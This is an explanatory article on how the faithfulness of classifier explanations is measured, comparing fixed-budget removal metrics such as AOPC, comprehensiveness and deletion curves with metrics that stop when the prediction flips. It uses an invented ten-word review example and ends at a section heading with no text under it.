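# Measuring the faithfulness of model explanations: fixed budgets, prediction flips and where to stop

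## What is a faithful explanation, and how does removing inputs test it?

A machine-learning classifier takes an input, such as a film review or a photograph, and returns a probability for each of several classes. Its prediction is the class with the highest probability. A deep neural network uses so many numerical weights to compute a prediction that nobody can work out the reasons for it by reading the weights. Over the past decade or so, researchers have built dozens of methods that produce an explanation of a single prediction after the network has made it.

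Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, count examples, rules and counterfactuals (descriptions of what would have had to differ for another outcome) among the forms of explanation. Two narrower forms, attributions and rationales, concern the input. An attribution is an importance score for every input feature, such as a word or a pixel, and is often shown as a heat map. A rationale is a set of features identified as important, without scores. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, write an attribution as a vector φ of *d* numbers, one per feature, and a rationale as a subset *R* of {1, …, *d*}. An attribution can be turned into a rationale by choosing a number *k* and keeping the *k* highest-scoring features, but the scores can't be recovered from the rationale because a set has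 no order. For that reason, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, consider methods that output sets less suitable for tests that remove features one after another.

Attribution methods often disagree. LIME, a popular one, fits a simple linear model to the classifier's responses to altered copies of the input. Integrated gradients adds up the classifier's gradients along a path from a blank reference input to the real one. Sarpong and Commey cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. When two explanations of the same review disagree, we need a better reason to trust one than how convincing it looks.

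### Faithful or merely convincing

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which earlier papers had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning behind the model's prediction, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. An explanation can have either without the other. For example, if a developer trains a separate text generator on explanations that people wrote and attaches it to a classifier, the generator's output will read well but may have no connection to what the classifier did.

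The opposite case occurs in image recognition. A classifier may tell a handwritten 3 from an 8 partly by the missing stroke on the left, so an accurate heat map highlights that empty area. A map that traced the whole 3 would look better but explain less of the classifier's decision. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, used this digit to show that a heat map represents what the classifier relies on, which need not match human intuition.

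The distinction matters most when someone acts on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the model's actual reasons. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it. Shanklin and colleagues add the examples of a clinician who wants to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a developer looking for the spurious feature behind an error. They also point out that a creditor in the United States that refuses a loan must by law tell the applicant the "principal reasons". The official interpretation of the regulation requires those reasons to describe accurately the factors the creditor actually considered.

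An unfaithful explanation can still help people decide when to rely on a model. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights, and their decisions improve, even though every highlight is false as an account of what the model used.

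### Why there is no answer key

Most machine learning benchmarks score a system against correct answers. For an explanation, the correct answer would be a record of what the model relied on, and normally nobody has one. People cannot supply it because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, anyone who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not need it.

In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) assembled seven text datasets in which annotators had marked the passages that support the right answer, and proposed scores for the overlap between those passages and a model's rationales. They were clear that this overlap measures plausibility and does not establish that the model relied on the passages, so human annotation cannot substitute for a test of faithfulness. Plausibility and faithfulness differ most when the model is wrong, because a faithful explanation should then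 identify what led to the mistake, while the annotators marked the evidence for the correct answer.

More annotation would not settle what a feature's importance means. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) points out that researchers have no agreed definition, so a faithfulness metric partly defines what it measures. Shanklin and colleagues find the ambiguity in the explanation itself, since a rationale can mean that the prediction depends on the named features or that those features would be enough to support it. If a review contains two glowing adjectives and either alone would produce the prediction, a rationale that names only one of them is right in the second sense but wrong in the first, because the model would predict the same class without it.

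The remaining option is to test an explanation through the model's behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg expected such tests to measure degrees of faithfulness rather than give a yes-or-no answer. An explanation is an approximation, so it loses information and will deviate from what the model did on some inputs. They call a strictly faithful method a "unicorn". They wanted graded measures that users could use to judge when a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or region of inputs, but they left the exact form of those measures open.

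### The removal test

An attribution is a claim about which features mattered most to a model's output. Anyone with access to the model can test this claim, because removing the top-ranked features should change the output and removing the bottom-ranked ones should hardly change it. Jacovi and Goldberg trace this reasoning to an assumption, which they report without endorsing, that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. In language, contributions often depend on each other. For example, the effect of removing "good" from "not good" depends on whether "not" is still there.

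Samek and colleagues set out the test in general form for images, and Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, run essentially the same loop on text:

1. Compute the attribution and sort the features from most to least important.
2. Remove the top feature. Masking replaces it with a neutral stand-in, such as the token that a language model uses for unknown words; deletion takes it out altogether, so that the text gets shorter.
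3. Run the model on the altered input.
4. Record the output, then go back to step 2 for the next feature, leaving the earlier ones out.

Let *r*₁, *r*₂, … be the features in order of importance and *g* the operation that removes a feature. The test starts from *x*⁽⁰⁾ = *x* and produces *x*⁽ᵏ⁾ = *g*(*x*⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾, *r*ₖ). The perturbation curve plots the probability of the originally predicted class at *x*⁽ᵏ⁾ against *k*. If the attribution is good, the curve should drop steeply at the start.

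Samek and colleagues removed squares of 9 by 9 pixels by filling them with random values, up to 100 squares or 15.7% of an image. They used 5,040 images from each of three collections and compared three heat-map methods with a random order of squares. Layer-wise relevance propagation gave the steepest fall in the model's score on all three collections. Another method, which ranks pixels by the size of the model's gradient, did worse than the random order on one collection. Samek and colleagues attributed this to the classifier having been trained on a different image collection. The test can therefore reveal that a method in actual use does worse than a random order, but even here the result depends on how the model behaves on inputs unlike its training data.

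The result of a removal test also depends on how the words are removed. Crothers and colleagues give an example from a positive film review, "The beautiful images and solemn words". The attribution ranks "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" highest, and the model initially gives the positive class a probability of about 99%. Masking those three words lowers the probability to 71.7%, while deleting them lowers it to 88.0%, even though the model and the explanation are the same. With either method, the probability then climbs back to around 95% as more words are removed.

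For images, the choice of stand-in for the removed pixels can change which method scores best. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, scored three attribution methods on handwritten digits, with lower scores better. When uniform noise replaced the removed pixels, layer-wise relevance propagation came last at 25.19 and the gradient-based saliency method came first at 20.23. With blurring, relevance propagation came first at 19.31 and saliency scored 22.96. Both stand-ins are common in the literature, and without known correct explanations to compare against, we can't tell which is right. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) also found that the stand-in heavily affects both scores and rankings. Every version of the test has the further problem that partly masked text and images are unlike ordinary data.

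### A ten-word example

In this invented example, a two-class model reads a ten-word film review and gives "positive" a probability of 0.95. The prediction changes to "negative" if that probability falls below 0.5. Two explanations, A and B, rank the ten words differently. A tester masks the words in each order and records the probability of "positive" after every step.

| Words masked | Explanation A | Explanation B |
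|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 7 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 9 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Each column is a perturbation curve. The curves must meet in the last row, because by then both orders have masked every word and the model receives the same blank review. The 0.35 there therefore describes the model rather than either explanation. B's curve is lower after one and two words are masked, and A's is lower after three through eight, so the tester has to decide which part of the curves counts when turning them into scores.

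### When to stop and what to record

That decision has two parts, the stopping rule and the recorded outcome. The stopping rule sets how many features the tester removes before taking a score. A fixed-budget metric removes an amount set in advance, such as three words or 20% of the text, while a flip-based metric removes features until the predicted class first changes. The recorded outcome is either how far the model's probability has moved or whether its label has changed.

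Descriptions of the field tend to merge the two. Crothers and colleagues, for instance, contrast removing features until the class changes with removing a preset number and comparing probabilities. That pairs each stopping rule with one outcome, but the pairing is only a habit. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, compared six common metrics for text, and three of them fill three of the four possible places:

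| Stopping rule | Records the change in probability | Records a change of label |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount | Comprehensiveness | Decision flip, most informative token |
| First change of class | None of the six in Chan and colleagues | Decision flip, fraction of tokens |

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted class's probability when the important features are removed. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021) uses two decision-flip metrics. The first removes only the word ranked most important and checks whether the label changes. The second keeps removing words until the label changes, and its score is the fraction of words removed.

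The empty place is for a test that stops when the predicted class changes and records how far the probability of the original class has fallen. Such a test is possible but not very attractive. In a two-class model, that probability will be below 0.5 at the stopping point whatever the explanation, so the fall mostly reflects the starting probability and the size of the last step.

The top row shows most clearly that the choices are separate, because researchers have scored the same removal both ways. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2023), which studies models that follow written directions through a building, erases the top *k* words once and reports both the fall in the chosen action's probability and whether the action changed. The same name can refer to either kind of score. DeYoung and colleagues used "comprehensiveness" for a measure based on probability,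 while *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses it for a measure that counts label changes, averaged over different values of *k*.

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues that the test should not record the label, because an attribution explains the score of one class, whereas the label depends on which class scores highest. If masking the most important pixel lowers the predicted class's score and the runner-up's score by the same large amount, the label stays the same and the test counts that pixel as unimportant. This can happen even in a linear model, where features contribute independently.

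The objection is strongest with many classes and raw scores. In the ten-word example, when one probability falls, the other rises. If A and B explain one of those probabilities, the label only shows whether it is above or below 0.5. This loses detail, because a fall from 0.95 to 0.51 counts as no change. But people often act on the label alone. If a lender refuses everyone above a set risk of default, an applicant whose estimated risk drops but stays above that limit still gets no loan.

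## How do metrics with a fixed budget work?

Most fixed-budget metrics record the model's predicted probability rather than its predicted label. They differ in how much of the input they remove and in how they combine the recorded probabilities. The best-known ones come from three papers, two on images and one on text. In the formulas below, *p*(*x*) is the probability that the model, given input *x*, assigns to the class it originally predicted.

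### Area over the perturbation curve

Samek and colleagues introduced the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, as the score for their removal test. The tester picks a number of steps *L* and averages the fall in the model's output over them:

AOPC = 1/(*L* + 1) × Σ [*p*(*x*⁽⁰⁾) − *p*(*x*⁽ᵏ⁾)], summed over *k* = 0, 1, …, *L*

The result is then averaged over all the test images. The *k* = 0 term is always zero because nothing has been removed yet, so dividing by *L* + 1 makes the score slightly smaller than the average of the *L* drops.

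They stopped at *L* = 100 because a comparison of heat maps is about the highly relevant regions, and the order of the irrelevant ones doesn't matter. They also plotted the AOPC for every *L* up to 100 instead of reporting a single number. This was wise, because on one collection of scene photographs, gradient-based heat maps were clearly better than a random order "at least initially".

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

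For text, DeYoung and colleagues paired comprehensiveness with a second score, sufficiency. Let *R* be the set of words in a rationale:

comprehensiveness = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*x* without *R*)

sufficiency = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*R* alone)

A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, because removing its words lowers the model's confidence, and low sufficiency, because the model stays confident when given only those words. (The name is confusing, since a low sufficiency score means that the words suffice.) Both scores can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident after the supposedly important words were removed, which suggests that they weren't the reason for its prediction.

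A rationale comes with its own budget, but the tester has to choose one for an attribution. DeYoung and colleagues did this in two ways. One was to use a single number *k* for each dataset, equal to the average length of the rationales that human annotators marked. Those rationales covered about 1.3% of the text in Evidence Inference, a dataset of articles on clinical trials, and 27.3% in e-SNLI, which asks whether one short sentence follows from another.

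The other way was to remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words and average the five results. They called this average AOPC as well, after Samek and colleagues. Using percentages made the measure usable across datasets whose documents differ greatly in length. Their formula counts the zero term and so divides the sum by six, while Chan and colleagues restate it with a division by five. The same model outputs therefore score 1.2 times as high under the restated formula. This doesn't change which explanation scores best within a paper, but it does affect comparisons between papers.

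DeYoung and colleagues used the five-point version to compare LIME, gradients and attention, the weights a network uses to combine information from different words. They also reported scores for a random order alongside each method, because the scores depend on the underlying model. On film reviews, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.187, against 0.058 for the random order, and a sufficiency of 0.093, against 0.330. LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets. The exception was Evidence Inference, where the classifier was poor and LIME scored only 0.006.

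The two scores can also rank methods differently. On e-SNLI, attention did better than the random order on comprehensiveness (0.105 to 0.081) but worse on sufficiency (0.583 to 0.487, where lower is better). Whether attention appears better than chance therefore depends on which score is reported.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, avoided choosing a stopping point by running the test to the end. Their deletion metric is the area under an image's perturbation curve, with the fraction of pixels removed on the horizontal axis. If the image has *d* features and the tester removes them one at a time, that area is

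deletion = 1/*d* × Σ *p*(*x*⁽ᵏ⁾), summed over *k* = 1, …, *d*

A small area means that the probability fell early, so lower is better. The insertion metric instead starts from an image without the original details, adds the pixels back, most important first, and measures the area under the rising curve, where higher is better. Insertion therefore resembles sufficiency at every budget, and deletion resembles comprehensiveness.

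Petsiuk and colleagues filled in missing pixels differently for each metric. For insertion, they started with a blurred canvas because adding pixels to it creates fewer sharp edges than adding them to a plain grey one. On a grey canvas, a classifier may mistake an oval visible region for a balloon. For deletion, they replaced pixels with a constant value because a good classifier can often infer what is in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

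Different kinds of heat map score well on deletion and insertion. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) explains that a map with a few sharp peaks does well on deletion because the probability drops quickly, while a more spread-out map does well on insertion because it also brings in secondary information. RISE, the attribution method that Petsiuk and colleagues proposed alongside the two metrics, averages the model's responses to many randomly masked copies of an image. It did especially well on insertion, while the method proposed in *Making Sense of Dependence* did best on deletion. *Making Sense of Dependence* prefers deletion because it starts from the real image and so tests the model near its normal inputs. However, only the early steps stay near those inputs. A full deletion curve also ends at a blank image, and the late steps count towards the area as much as the early ones.

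| Metric | Budget | Better score |
|---|---|---|
| AOPC (Samek and colleagues) | Every step up to a preset *L* | Higher |
| Comprehensiveness, single *k* | Average length of a human rationale | Higher |
| Sufficiency, single *k* | The same number of words, kept instead of removed | Lower |
| Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, averaged | 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words | As above |
| Deletion | Every step until nothing is left | Lower |
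| Insertion | Every step until the image is complete | Higher |

### The ten-word review, scored

The invented film review from the previous section shows how much depends on the budget. The model starts at 0.95, and the fall from there gives the comprehensiveness of explanations A and B:

| Words masked | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (10%) | 0.05 | 0.30 | B |
| 2 (20%) | 0.35 | 0.40 | B |
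| 5 (50%) | 0.55 | 0.47 | A |
| Mean of these three | 0.32 | 0.39 | B |
| Mean of all ten steps | 0.494 | 0.488 | A |

Every row uses the same model, explanations and masking, so any change in the ranking comes from the budget alone. The AOPC ranking also changes with *L*. B is ahead for any *L* up to five, the two tie exactly at six, and A is ahead from seven on. The deletion areas, 0.456 for A and 0.462 for B, give the same ranking as the mean over all ten steps because each area is 0.95 minus that mean.

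The standard five-point grid is also hard to apply to a text this short, because 1% of ten words is a tenth of a word. If the tester rounds up, they mask one word at each of the first three points, and the averages are 0.21 for A and 0.35 for B. If they round down, they mask nothing at the first two points, and the averages are 0.19 for A and 0.23 for B. B leads both times, but by 0.14 with rounding up and only 0.04 with rounding down.

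Now suppose the tester keeps only the top two words and masks the other eight. The model gives "positive" a probability of 0.85 on A's two words and 0.70 on B's (both values are invented). Sufficiency at 20% is 0.10 for A and 0.25 for B, so A is better, although B was better on comprehensiveness at the same budget. The rankings differ because A's two words are stronger evidence by themselves, but other words in the review can partly replace them. Removing A's words therefore lowers the probability less than removing B's.

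### The case for a budget, and the case against

Combining a fixed budget with probabilities is useful mainly because it gives graded scores. Any change in the model's output affects the score, so two explanations can score differently even when neither changes the prediction.

The number of model runs is also known in advance. With the five-point grid, the tester runs the model six times per explanation, once on the original text and once for each budget. DeYoung and colleagues pointed out that this takes little computation compared with counting how many words must be removed before the prediction flips. Longer curves, however, can take a lot of computation. Samek and colleagues needed about 36 hours on a 20-core workstation for two removal configurations of 5,040 images each. Articles in Evidence Inference average 4,761 tokens, so a word-by-word deletion curve for one of them would take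 thousands of runs for a single explanation.

A third advantage is that the metric removes the same amount of input for every method. If it removes two words from a review for each of two attributions, the difference between their scores comes from which words they ranked first. A metric that stops at a flip may remove two words for one attribution and eight for the other, so the final inputs differ in length as well as content.

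One objection is that *k* is arbitrary, and DeYoung and colleagues acknowledged that their approach forces them to choose it. Using the length of human rationales gives a reason for the choice, but it makes a measure that is supposed to depend only on the model also depend on people, and on what the annotators were asked to do. In the validation data for film reviews, the ordinary rationales covered 7.45% of the text. When DeYoung and colleagues collected exhaustive rationales, in which annotators marked all the supporting evidence, they covered 19.1%. For a review of average length, this would raise the number of words removed from about 58 to about 148, even though the model is the same.

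With a budget of *k* words, a metric also removes as many words from a short review as from a long one. A percentage budget grows with the text, but the amount of evidence may not. Twenty per cent of an average Evidence Inference article is about 950 tokens, roughly fifteen times as many as the annotators marked, while twenty per cent of an average e-SNLI pair is three tokens.

Even inputs of equal length can hold very different amounts of evidence. Samek and colleagues found that heat maps beat the random order by much less on two collections of scene photographs than on a collection dominated by single objects. Their explanation was that cluttered scenes contain evidence almost everywhere. A small fall in probability at a fixed budget can therefore mean that the explanation is poor, or that the rest of the input still holds plenty of evidence.

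### Does averaging over every budget remove the choice?

The deletion curve uses every budget, so nobody has to justify choosing 10% or 20%. Averaging over those budgets still involves a choice, because the average is a weighted sum and using every budget just sets the weights.

To see this, let *d*ᵢ be the fall in probability when the tester masks the *i*-th word. That fall shows up at budget *i* and at every larger budget, so the mean over all ten steps of the example is

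1.0 *d*₁ + 0.9 *d*₂ + 0.8 *d*₃ + … + 0.1 *d*₁₀

The grid of 10%, 20% and 50% gives *d*₁ a weight of 1, *d*₂ a weight of 2/3, *d*₃ to *d*₅ a weight of 1/3 each, and the rest a weight of 0. Choosing an average therefore means deciding how much a late fall should count. A wins under the equal average because it gains 0.36 in total at steps three to eight, while B gains 0.30 at steps one and two. Dividing the difference of 0.06 by ten steps gives A's lead of 0.006.

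Weighting all budgets equally over the full range may not be neutral. Half the weight falls on budgets where most of the input has been removed and what remains is unlike the model's training data. Samek and colleagues argued for stopping early because the order of the unimportant regions doesn't matter, which is also a reason to give those budgets less weight. The weights affect the ranking only when the curves cross, because an explanation with the lower curve at every step scores better under any weights. A tester can check whether the curves cross by plotting them before averaging.

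Averaging still leaves other settings to choose, such as the number of steps and the order of removal. Møller and colleagues cite earlier work showing that removal metrics are sensitive to both.

### The same number of words for different types of explanation

Removing equal amounts of input is simple when every explanation ranks single words, but harder when explanations use different units. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compares three types of explanation on tasks with two texts, such as checking a claim against a piece of evidence. The first type scores single tokens, the second scores pairs of tokens with one from each text, and the third scores pairs of longer spans, so the top item usually covers more than two tokens in the third type. If the top *k* items were removed for each type, the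 span explanation would remove far more of the input and could score better for that reason alone.

Their solution is a dynamic threshold. For an input *x* and a number *k*, the tester counts the distinct tokens in the top *k* span pairs:

θ(*x*, *k*) = number of distinct tokens in the top *k* span pairs for *x*

The tester then goes down the lists of single tokens and token pairs until they also cover θ(*x*, *k*) tokens. The tester now removes the same number of tokens for all three types, and that number adapts to each input. The removal loop is otherwise unchanged. Sun and colleagues scored it with the label-based comprehensiveness from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which includes their paper as a chapter. Their sufficiency score is the share of cases in which the label stays the same, so higher is better, unlike in DeYoung and colleagues' definition.

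Sun and colleagues ran twelve comparisons, covering every combination of two datasets, two language models and three underlying attribution techniques. Single tokens had the highest comprehensiveness in seven and token pairs in five, so spans never came first. On sufficiency, spans came first in seven and single tokens in three. Sun and colleagues suggest that spans include connecting words that the model doesn't rely on, which wastes part of the budget when the tester removes them. When the tester keeps only the explanation, those words make the remaining text more coherent. This would explain both results, though they didn't test it directly. On the fact-checking dataset, however, the span and pair explanations barely beat randomly selected tokens on sufficiency, if at all.

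The dynamic threshold makes the comparison between explanation types fairer, but the budget is still arbitrary because one of the types being compared determines it for all of them. If the algorithm that groups tokens into spans produced longer spans, the metric would remove more tokens for every explanation, and the ranking could change for the reasons seen in the ten-word review.

### When one ranking is best at every budget

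Møller and colleagues worked out a condition under which the choice of budget stops mattering. Let *T*ₙ be the set of *n* features that best preserves the model's output when the tester masks everything else. Their monotonicity condition is that these sets are nested:

*T*ₙ ⊂ *T*ₙ₊₁ for every *n*

If the best set of features at each size contains the best set at the size below, so that the best four always include the best three, we can rank the features in the order in which they join the sets. The top *n* features of that ranking are then the best choice for every *n*. Its insertion curve is therefore at least as high as any other at every point, and has the largest area however the budgets are weighted.

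Counterexamples are easy to find in language. Suppose a review contains "decent" and "not bad". On its own, "decent" may preserve the positive prediction better than any other single word, but "not" and "bad" together may preserve it better than "decent" with either of them. The best pair then leaves out the best single word, so no ranking can be right for budgets of both one and two words.

Møller and colleagues concede that monotonicity is "arguably unrealistic for many real world models". They add that their method doesn't require it, and that anyone who presents a single heat map implicitly assumes it, since otherwise each *k* would need its own map. That last claim seems too strong, because a single map can also be a compromise that does reasonably well over a range of budgets, in which case the weights matter again.

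The proof also concerns features that the tester keeps. In the paper's formulas, the deletion curve removes the least important features first, so it passes through the same masked images as the insertion curve and adds no new information if the stand-in is the same. Petsiuk and colleagues remove the most important features first. The best features to keep need not be the most damaging to remove, as with A and B at 20%. A ranking that is ideal for insertion may therefore not be ideal for their version of deletion.

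### Optimising the curve directly

One can train a system to maximise the area under the curve, but calculating that area exactly takes a lot of computation. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 possible budgets, and each one requires a run of the model. Møller and colleagues therefore sample budgets at random and average the results, which gives the correct area in expectation. They also prove that, for curves between 0 and 1, the chance of being off by more than *t* with *n* sampled budgets is at most about 2 exp(−2*nt*²). Around 740 budgets are therefore enough to keep the error within 0.05 with 95% probability, whatever the shape of the curve.

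Training can use far fewer budgets because the errors average out over many images. Ra-NEM trains a second network to produce a heat map while the explained model stays frozen. At each training step it draws a random *k*, keeps the *k* pixels with the highest scores, and replaces the rest with zeros, noise or a blurred version of the image. It then adjusts the second network to raise the frozen model's probability for the original class. A hard cut-off after *k* pixels provides no useful gradient, so Ra-NEM adds random noise to the scores and uses a smooth threshold to compute the gradient. On a ResNet50 classifier, it scored 0.520 with one sampled budget per image, 0.607 with six and 0.617 with eight. Training with eight budgets took nearly four times as long as with one.

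That score is the insertion area minus the deletion area, so higher is better. Møller and colleagues compared nine methods on four image classifiers, using 1,000 images:

| Classifier | Ra-NEM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.607 | 0.568 (RISE) |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.440 (NEMt, an earlier trained method) |
| ViT | 0.506 | 0.456 (integrated gradients) |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.532 (RISE) |

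Ra-NEM came first on three classifiers and fifth on VGG16, and its average of 0.494 was the highest of the nine. These results are good, but Ra-NEM was trained to maximise nearly the same quantity that they measure. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) warn about this in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, citing work which shows that optimising a removal score can produce removal orders that change the prediction as much as possible without reflecting how the model normally behaves.

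Møller and colleagues ran checks relevant to this worry. When they replaced the explained model's weights with random ones, the heat maps changed almost completely, with a rank correlation of 0.051 between old and new. So Ra-NEM doesn't just outline the object in the picture regardless of the model. As they acknowledge, this is unsurprising, because Ra-NEM's only input is the model's internal representations, not the image.

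Møller and colleagues also rescored three methods on ConvNeXt, using noise, zeros and blur in turn as the stand-in. Ra-NEM scored best each time, followed by RISE and then integrated gradients, and they describe this ranking as stable. But in their main evaluation of the same classifier, with zeros for deletion and blur for insertion, integrated gradients beat RISE by 0.332 to 0.253. Changing the stand-in therefore reversed the order of these two methods, though Ra-NEM stayed ahead of both.

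The most informative check uses a metric with a different stopping rule, the Minimal Deletion Set, which measures how much of the image must be altered before the predicted class changes. Lower is better. On ResNet50, Ra-NEM needed 16.8% of the image, RISE 24.2% and integrated gradients 31.3%. On ConvNeXt, the figures were 21.2%, 43.8% and 53.2%. Ra-NEM never trained on label changes, so a ranking optimised over random budgets also changed the predicted class with less of the image altered. But the comparison covers only two rival methods and leaves out VGG16, the one classifier on which Ra-NEM had done badly.

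## How do metrics that stop when the prediction changes work?

With a flip-based metric, the tester doesn't choose how many features to remove. The model's responses determine the number:

1. Remove the features one at a time, as in any removal test, starting with the most important.
2. After each removal, compare the predicted class with the original one.
3. Stop at the first change of class, and divide the number of features removed by the number in the original input.

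The result is the flip point. If *c*(*x*) is the class that the model predicts for an input *x* with *n* features, then

flip point = 1/*n* × the smallest *k* for which *c*(*x*⁽ᵏ⁾) ≠ *c*(*x*)

A lower flip point is better, because a good explanation puts the features that the prediction depends on at the top. In the ten-word review, the probability of "positive" first falls below 0.5 after three words in A's order and after five in B's. The flip point is 0.3 for A and 0.5 for B, so A scores better here, whereas B scored better on comprehensiveness at one or two words.

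### One rule under several names

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, and Crothers and colleagues both describe their versions of this rule as close to an earlier one by Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016). In *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, Arras and colleagues trained a network to sort newsgroup posts into twenty topics, then deleted words one after another and recorded the share of posts it still classified correctly after each deletion. They did not stop at a flip or choose a fixed number of words, so their result is one accuracy curve for the whole test set rather than a stopping point for each post.

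*Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018) turned the idea into a score for a single document. The score, called the switching point, is the share of words that the tester must delete before the prediction switches to another class. Nguyen ranked words by their importance for the predicted class, whereas Arras and colleagues had ranked them by their importance for the correct topic and so needed to know the correct answers.

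In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) applied the rule inside the network to test whether large attention weights show which words or sentences a decision depends on. They set the weights to zero one at a time, largest first, until the decision flipped, and each time rescaled the rest to add up to one. Without the rescaling, the network's representation of the document would have shrunk in a way that never happened in training. They also tried ranking the weights by gradients. In all 16 of their models that took a word's context into account, the gradient ranking was the first to flip the decision at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking was. In several tests, they had to zero nearly all of the typical document's attention weights before the decision changed.

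DFFOT, short for "decision flip, fraction of tokens", is the name that Chan and colleagues use for the same fraction. They credit it to Serrano and Smith, but the two versions treat non-flipping inputs differently. Zafar and colleagues call the fraction infidelity, while Crothers and colleagues subtract its mean from one to get fidelity. For *K* texts, where text *i* has *n*ᵢ tokens and changes class after the tester masks *C*ᵢ of them,

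fidelity = 1 − 1/*K* × Σ *C*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ, summed over *i* = 1, …, *K*

On the ten-word review alone, A has a fidelity of 0.7 and B of 0.5.

| Version | What the tester does | Non-flipping input | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching point (Nguyen) | Deletes words | No rule given | Lower |
| Attention erasure (Serrano and Smith) | Sets attention weights to zero | Left out | Lower |
| DFFOT (Chan and colleagues) | Removes tokens | Scores 1 | Lower |
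| Infidelity (Zafar and colleagues) | Masks tokens | Scores 100% | Lower |
| Fidelity (Crothers and colleagues) | Masks tokens | Scores 0 | Higher |

### Does the switching point recover a known ranking?

Nguyen tested the switching point on film reviews and on newsgroup posts about Christianity or atheism. One of her two classifiers was a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each word, so the best possible ranking is known. Word omission, which scores each word by the effect of deleting it alone, produces that ranking. The other classifier was a small neural network. The table gives the average share of words that she had to delete:

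| Explanation | Reviews, logistic regression | Posts, logistic regression | Reviews, neural network | Posts, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 65.9% | 86.2% | 68.4% | 88.8% |
| LIME, 500 samples | 17.5% | 43.9% | 19.7% | 53.3% |
| LIME, 5,000 samples | 4.7% | 19.0% | 6.6% | 25.9% |
| Word omission | 4.5% | 16.0% | 6.4% | 26.6% |
| Gradient (saliency) | – | – | 6.4% | 22.3% |

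On the logistic regression, the switching point ranks the methods correctly. LIME improves with more samples and comes close to the known optimum without reaching it. This is good evidence for the metric, but only for a model in which words contribute independently, as the removal test assumes.

For the neural network and the newsgroup posts, the gradient ranking beat word omission by four percentage points on the switching point, which depended on the order of about a quarter of the text. On AOPC, which covered only the first ten words, word omission was very slightly ahead, at 0.1422 to 0.1418.

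Nguyen also found that the switching point rose with the classifier's confidence. On the film reviews, the rank correlation between the two was 0.81 to 0.93 for LIME, word omission and gradients. A high switching point may therefore mean that the explanation is poor or that the classifier was very confident to begin with. AOPC was about as strongly correlated with confidence, so the problem isn't limited to metrics based on flips. The effect of confidence matters less when every explanation method is scored on the same texts.

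### Does a better switching point help people?

In a second experiment, Nguyen showed crowdworkers a text with ten or twenty highlighted words and asked them to guess the neural network's prediction, whether or not that prediction was correct. She sampled correct and incorrect predictions of each class, and five workers judged each item, giving 15,300 judgements. On film reviews, workers guessed correctly 52% of the time with random highlights, 80% with LIME using 500 samples, and 85% to 87% with the three better methods.

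The average results therefore follow the switching point fairly well, but the results for individual explanations follow it only weakly. Nguyen calls the correlations moderate. The largest was −0.28, for positive reviews that the network had classified as negative. For one group of correctly classified newsgroup posts, the correlation had the opposite sign to the one expected. The result was clearer in a regression on the film reviews that controlled for the network's confidence and the type of prediction. The share of correct guesses was about 3.7 percentage points lower when the switching point was ten percentage points higher.

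The two measures can disagree, as they did on one e-mail from the atheism newsgroup. Any reader could tell where it came from, but the network confidently assigned it to Christianity. The highlighted words included "thank", "seminary" and "proofs". Deleting a small share of the words changed the prediction, so the explanation scored well by the switching point. But the workers guessed "atheism", because the highlighted words meant little to them. The explanation may well have been faithful without being plausible, so the workers' mistake is not evidence against the switching point as a measure of faithfulness.

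### The case for stopping at the flip

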